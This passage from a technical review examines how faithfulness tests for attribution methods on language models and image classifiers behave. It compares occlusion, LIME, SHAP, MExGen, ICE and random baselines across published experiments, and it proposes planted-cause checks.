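For free-form answers, the analyst also has to choose the score $f$. Shilpika and colleagues test attributions on six language models by holding one response fixed and measuring its probability. *Tracing the Evidence* does the same, but it also ranks tokens by the absolute size of their scores, rescales the curve to run from 1 to 0, and replaces each value with the lowest one so far. If the probability goes from 0.80 to 0.40, back up to 0.60 and down to 0.30, the rescaled values are 1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0,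 but the published curve would show 1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0, hiding that removing the second token made the answer more likely.

### Why the test can share the method's faults

The standard check removes units and records the drop in the score. Occlusion computes its attributions the same way, so its good results are partly guaranteed. Zhou and Shah prove this for two common tests. The first checks whether removing the top-ranked word changes the predicted label, and the second measures the correlation between each word's attribution and the drop in score when only that word is removed. No method can beat occlusion on either test, because occlusion uses those drops as its attributions.

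Shapley values have a similar advantage on another test, which checks whether the attributions add up to the total change in the output. Sarpong and Commey describe this test and point out that any method designed to guarantee this passes trivially.

A check that uses the same procedure as the attribution method also misses some of that method's errors. Occlusion undervalues words that repeat one another's meaning, such as the adjectives in Zhou and Shah's example "This movie is great, superb and beautiful", and a test that removes one word at a time does not detect this. If a word scores highly only because deleting it breaks the sentence, the deletion test confirms the score because it breaks the sentence in the same way.

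Comprehensiveness and sufficiency avoid the problem with the adjectives because they remove several words together. But Zhou and Shah show that a search can build an explanation directly to score well on them. Their search ranks the words one at a time, keeping the 100 partial rankings with the best comprehensiveness minus sufficiency at each step. They tested it on a RoBERTa classifier of film-review sentences.

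| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.740 | 0.020 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| Shapley values (SHAP) | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 |
| Random ranking | 0.218 | 0.212 |

If these scores measured the quality of an explanation, there would be little reason to use LIME. Zhou and Shah accept this conclusion and recommend the search. They had worried that it would exploit quirks of the two measures, but it also did well on average on other removal tests and was competitive in tests with a known correct answer. The table also shows that the older methods, LIME, SHAP and occlusion, all did far better than a random ranking on this classifier.

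### The best evidence that the methods work

For generated text, the strongest results come from MExGen. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared its three attribution methods with PartitionSHAP, an existing tool that divides a text into spans and estimates each span's Shapley value. They allowed PartitionSHAP at least as many model runs as MExGen. The table gives the area under the perturbation curve for the first 20% of tokens removed; higher is better.

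| Task and model | C-LIME | Shapley variant | Occlusion | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM summaries, DistilBART | 13.6 | 13.8 | 13.1 | 9.4 |
| XSUM summaries, Flan-UL2 | 17.2 | 17.4 | 16.7 | 13.7 |
| XSUM summaries, Llama-3-8B | 22.4 | 22.2 | 22.1 | 20.2 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, DistilBART | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, Flan-UL2 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
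| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, Llama-3-8B | 26.4 | 26.3 | 26.1 | 22.1 |
| SQuAD answers, Flan-T5-Large | 62.7 | 61.1 | 60.2 | 58.8 |
| SQuAD answers, Llama-3-8B | 56.4 | 57.0 | 54.9 | 38.5 |

All three MExGen methods beat PartitionSHAP in seven of the eight rows. The exception is Flan-UL2 on CNN/Daily Mail, though MExGen's curves were still higher there for the first 5% of tokens. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that PartitionSHAP catches up later because it removes larger parts of the text when it computes its scores. The numbers are comparable only within a row, since some rows use log probability and others use a text-based scalarizer.

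The test favours MExGen because it deletes sentences and phrases, as MExGen does, and usually measures the change with the same scalarizer. But the shared scalarizer cannot explain the whole advantage, because C-LIME sometimes beat PartitionSHAP even when C-LIME had used BERTScore and the test used log probability, the score PartitionSHAP had explained. A more serious problem is that the comparison has no random ranking. An area of 13.8 is clearly better than 9.4, but without that baseline we cannot tell how much of either would come from deleting a random 20% of a news article.

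Monteiro Paes and colleagues also asked two models to rank the parts of an article by how important each part was to the summary. To make the task easier, they numbered the parts and asked only for a list of numbers. The next table compares those rankings with the best MExGen method for each row.

| Task and model | Score used | Best MExGen method | Model's own ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM, Granite-3.3 | Log probability | 19.0 | 9.5 |
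| XSUM, Granite-3.3 | BARTScore | 15.4 | 12.4 |
| XSUM, DeepSeek-V3 | BARTScore | 12.7 | 10.5 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, Granite-3.3 | Log probability | 17.4 | 7.1 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, Granite-3.3 | BARTScore | 11.9 | 8.9 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, DeepSeek-V3 | BARTScore | 14.1 | 13.5 |

MExGen did better in every comparison, but the margins varied widely. On XSUM, its area was twice that of Granite's own ranking when the test scored the original summary, but only 24% larger when Granite wrote a new summary and BARTScore was used to compare the two. With DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, MExGen's lead on CNN/Daily Mail was small, and plain occlusion tied with the model's own ranking at 13.5. A capable model can apparently list important passages nearly as well as MExGen by this test, without the extra runs. The list may reflect what any good reader would consider important in the article, so its score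 does not show that DeepSeek-V3 can observe how it wrote the summary.

In an early study, *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) found no clear gap between ChatGPT's explanations of its own answers and perturbation-based ones. They had ChatGPT classify 100 sentences from film reviews and give each word an importance score. When it gave the label first and the scores afterwards, the scores had a comprehensiveness of 0.27, the same as LIME's and higher than occlusion's 0.20. LIME needed an average of 183 altered versions and about 20 minutes per sentence.

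Those results are better evidence about the test than about ChatGPT. In theory, occlusion scores should correlate perfectly with the drops in confidence when single words are removed, but the measured correlations were 0.00 and −0.02. Huang and colleagues could not see the model's probabilities, so they prompted it to give its confidence as a number, which rarely changed when one word was missing. Most words were therefore tied, and random tie-breaking determined their order. The explanations also differed greatly from one another but scored similarly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the tests may have been too weak to separate good explanations from bad ones, or that all the explanations were mediocre.

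### LIME against guess and check

Hase and colleagues compared LIME with a simple alternative, random search, on BERT classifiers. Random search draws random sets of words, computes the test score for each, and returns the best set. Every method could use about 1,000 passes through the model per explanation. The main comparison covered five datasets, each with ordinary classifiers and with classifiers also trained on incomplete texts.

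Random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of the ten comparisons, by up to 21.5 points on a 100-point scale. LIME did better on comprehensiveness in seven of the ten, but by no more than 7.5 points.

This result is weaker evidence against LIME than it may seem. Random search uses the test to score 1,000 randomly chosen sets of words and keeps the highest-scoring one, whereas LIME does not use the test. The result shows that 1,000 guesses can be enough to find a set that scores well, which supports Zhou and Shah's point that the scores are easy to optimise directly.

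Some of the winning scores are also suspicious. On a dataset of questions about medical trials, random search had a sufficiency score of −17, meaning the classifier was on average 17 points more confident after losing half or more of the document. Hase and colleagues argue that unfamiliar inputs make the measures easier to optimise, because a search can more easily find a set of words that pushes the model's confidence to an extreme. Training the classifiers on incomplete texts made such inputs familiar, and the scores got worse. On a task that compares two sentences, the sufficiency of random search went from −1.5 to 15.4, and comprehensiveness fell by up to 24 points across the datasets. A good score for an ordinary classifier can therefore partly reflect how erratically it responds to incomplete text.

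### ICE: comparison with random words

Basu and Chakraborty published ICE in March 2026 to address the missing comparison with chance. Their test compares the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranks highest with 50 random sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the explanation beats, so an uninformative explanation should score about 50%. Their comparison of placeholders with deletion used the same test.

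The earlier example of two words that preserve 79% of a prediction also comes from ICE. The model classifies "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive, and the explanation selects "gorgeous" and "seductive". Infilling gives a different result from deletion.

| | Deletion | Infilling |
|---|---|---|
| Text that remains | gorgeous seductive | gorgeous a seductive an |
| Score (originally 0.78) | 0.72 | 0.61 |
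| Share of the prediction preserved | 79% | 39% |
| Win rate | 92% | 68% |

The columns differ only in the operator. Basu and Chakraborty call the explanation "faithful" in one case and "weakly faithful" in the other, although 68% would also count as faithful by their 60% cut-off.

The test covered seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four English classification tasks. It scored attributions based on attention weights and on gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in the input. The largest gap between deletion and infilling came from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that judged whether one sentence follows from another. Its attention-based explanations had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion but 42.6% with infilling, while its gradient explanations scored 83.7% with deletion and 83.4% with infilling. An analyst using deletion would therefore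 slightly prefer attention, while one using infilling would strongly prefer gradients and conclude that attention was worse than chance.

Most gaps were smaller. In 5 of 28 attention comparisons, switching the operator moved the win rate across 55%, the minimum for positive evidence in ICE. Which operator gave the higher win rate also depended on the length of the text. For the same Llama model on long film reviews, infilling scored higher, at 91.8% against 71.3% for deletion, probably because deleting 80% of a long review leaves little that resembles a review.

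Explanations did worse than random tokens in 18 of the 56 settings with deletion. Fourteen of these involved gradients, which often gave the highest score to a word such as "a" at the start of a sentence. Nine of the 18 had win rates between 45% and 50%, and several of those may be no worse than chance, because the confidence intervals that ICE reports for other settings often extend four to six points either way. Some failures were clear, such as the 29.5% win rate for gradient explanations of GPT-2 on the task that compares two sentences.

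GPT-2 also shows how easily a verdict can change. Rewording the instructions for that task raised the gradient win rate from 14.7% to 68.6%. With either wording, the model was right about a third of the time, no better than guessing among three labels, so the test was ranking explanations of guesses.

Basu and Chakraborty also checked whether faithful explanations resemble human ones. On the same task, they correlated each explanation's win rate with its overlap with the words human annotators had marked as reasons. The correlation was below 0.04 in magnitude for all three models they examined. With about 400 examples per model, the study could have missed a correlation weaker than 0.14, but a strong relationship is very unlikely. Agreement with human highlights is therefore poor evidence that an attribution describes the model.

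ICE's main experiments covered only classification and did not include occlusion or LIME, so they undermine the removal test more directly than they undermine perturbation methods. An appendix tests LIME on BERT classifiers. On short film reviews, LIME scored best of four methods and did significantly better than random sets for 11.4% of texts. On four other datasets, it did significantly better for none.

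LIME could have received any of those zeros even after beating all 100 random sets on 49 of 500 texts. With 100 random sets per text, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.0099. ICE also corrects for testing many texts at once. Under the usual rule for that correction, with 500 texts and a limit of 0.10, a p-value of 0.0099 counts as significant only if at least 50 texts reach it.

In the comparison closest to free-form generation, Basu and Chakraborty tested ICE against the conventional approach on written reasoning, using reasoning steps as the units. They covered 120 settings across ten large models and six tasks. The verdicts on comprehensiveness differed in 44% of cases, and in 92% of those the conventional score was positive while ICE's was not. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on common-sense questions, removing the selected steps did a lot of damage, giving a comprehensiveness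 of 0.95, but removing other steps also did a lot of damage, so the win rate was only 19%.

The warfarin table shows the same effect on a small scale. A ranking that puts the knee first, the warfarin second and the age third has a comprehensiveness of 0.24. This is below the average of 0.26 over all six possible rankings, although it looks respectable beside the best possible score of 0.355.

### When the replacement decides the winner

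The gap between deletion and infilling also appears outside language models. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, ran deletion tests on more than 15 attribution methods for an image classifier and varied what replaced the removed pixels. The ranking of the methods changed with the replacement.

The best ranking of inputs can depend on how a test changes them, and this has been proved even for a linear model, where the true influence of each input is easy to see. Suppose the output is $x_1 + 3x_2$, with $x_1 = 5$ and $x_2 = 1$. Replacing an input with zero changes the output by 5 for $x_1$ and by 3 for $x_2$, so the best ranking puts $x_1$ first, as occlusion does. If the test instead adds a random number between 0 and 1 to an input, the output changes on average by 0.5 for $x_1$ and by 1.5 for $x_2$. The best ranking now puts $x_2$ first, as a method based only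 on gradients does. Each test correctly measures the effect of its own change, so a researcher can determine which method scores better by choosing how to change the inputs.

The rankings were much more stable when Picard and colleagues started from an empty image and added the most important pixels first, which is the counterpart of sufficiency. They warn against relying on that stability because about 80% of the score came from images very unlike the training data, so the test mainly rewarded methods that quickly made the image look normal again. They also found that replacements that removed more information made the images stranger, and no existing replacement avoided this trade-off.

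### What better checks could show for free-form answers

The simplest improvement is to compare removing the top-ranked passage with removing randomly chosen passages of the same length. If the top-ranked sentence of a long prompt has 12 words, the comparison uses other passages of about 12 words. This corrects for the disturbance that any deletion causes in a language model, and it would supply the comparison missing from MExGen's results. The test takes little compute when the original answer stays fixed, since 50 random passages require 51 passes through the model, including one for the top-ranked sentence. If the model instead generates new answers and each version of the prompt needs 32 runs, the test requires 1,632 answers.

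Using more than one operator is another safeguard. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the task that compares two sentences, deletion and infilling gave attention win rates of 77.3% and 77.5%, and their agreement is better evidence than either figure alone. For the warfarin prompt, an analyst could delete the clause and also replace it with several neutral facts. If the advice changes every time, the cause is probably not a broken sentence or one unlucky replacement.

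Agreement between the two operators still doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful. Basu and Chakraborty tried to validate it on cases with a known outcome. In four of them, the gradient had selected a word such as "a" instead of the adjectives, and both operators correctly gave that selection a win rate of zero. Their examples of faithful explanations are less convincing, because the main evidence of faithfulness was a high win rate under both operators.

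A fair comparison must also keep the same amount of text for every method. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that an existing "soft" test does not do this. The test keeps each token with a probability equal to its attribution score, so it keeps more text for methods that give higher scores. On film reviews with a Llama model, it kept an average of 80 words for random scores, but only about 20 for most of the attribution methods. The random scores then ranked second out of eight on the sufficiency measure.

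Their correction raises every score $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$ and chooses $\alpha$ so that all methods keep the same average share $\pi$ of the $m$ tokens:

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For example, scores of 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09 keep 42% of the tokens on average. To keep 60%, the analyst sets $\alpha = 0.5$, which changes the scores to 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 without changing their order.

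Huang and Chan's experiments include two free-form tasks, explaining why characters in short stories act as they do and writing biographies. They measured how the probability of every fifth generated token changed. With the correction, every attribution method beat random scores on sufficiency in both tasks and with both models. The results on comprehensiveness were far less clear. In one model's biographies, random scores beat five of the eight methods. Huang and Chan report that the methods generally beat random scores only when the test kept more than half of the text. The models may need that much context to do the task at all, or the methods may rank the wrong words highest. Huang and Chan did not test LIME or ordinary occlusion, and they removed tokens by setting their embeddings to zero, which has the problems described earlier.

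All of these improvements still infer influence from removal. A more independent test is to plant a known cause in a model and check whether an explanation finds it. Huang and colleagues describe evaluations that do this by changing the training data and retraining the model so that it can be accurate only by using a particular clue. They left this for later work because retraining a commercial model was expensive and inflexible.

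For free-form answers, an analyst can plant the cause in the prompt instead. Suppose the user adds, "She can only swallow liquids", and the chatbot now recommends paracetamol syrup, which it never mentioned in many runs without that sentence. An attribution for that recommendation should rank the new sentence first. The analyst can then add a second sentence with the same information, such as "Tablets make her choke", to see whether the method still finds the cause when either sentence alone is enough to produce the recommendation. The earlier experiments with planted instructions worked similarly, and they showed that occlusion failed when an attack appeared five times.

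Planted causes are usually stronger and more obvious than the influences in an ordinary prompt, so a method that finds them may still miss subtler ones. Failing to find them is more informative than finding them. Planted causes can also be used to check the removal test. If a ranking misses the planted sentence about liquids but still scores high on comprehensiveness for the syrup recommendation, the removal test is at fault.
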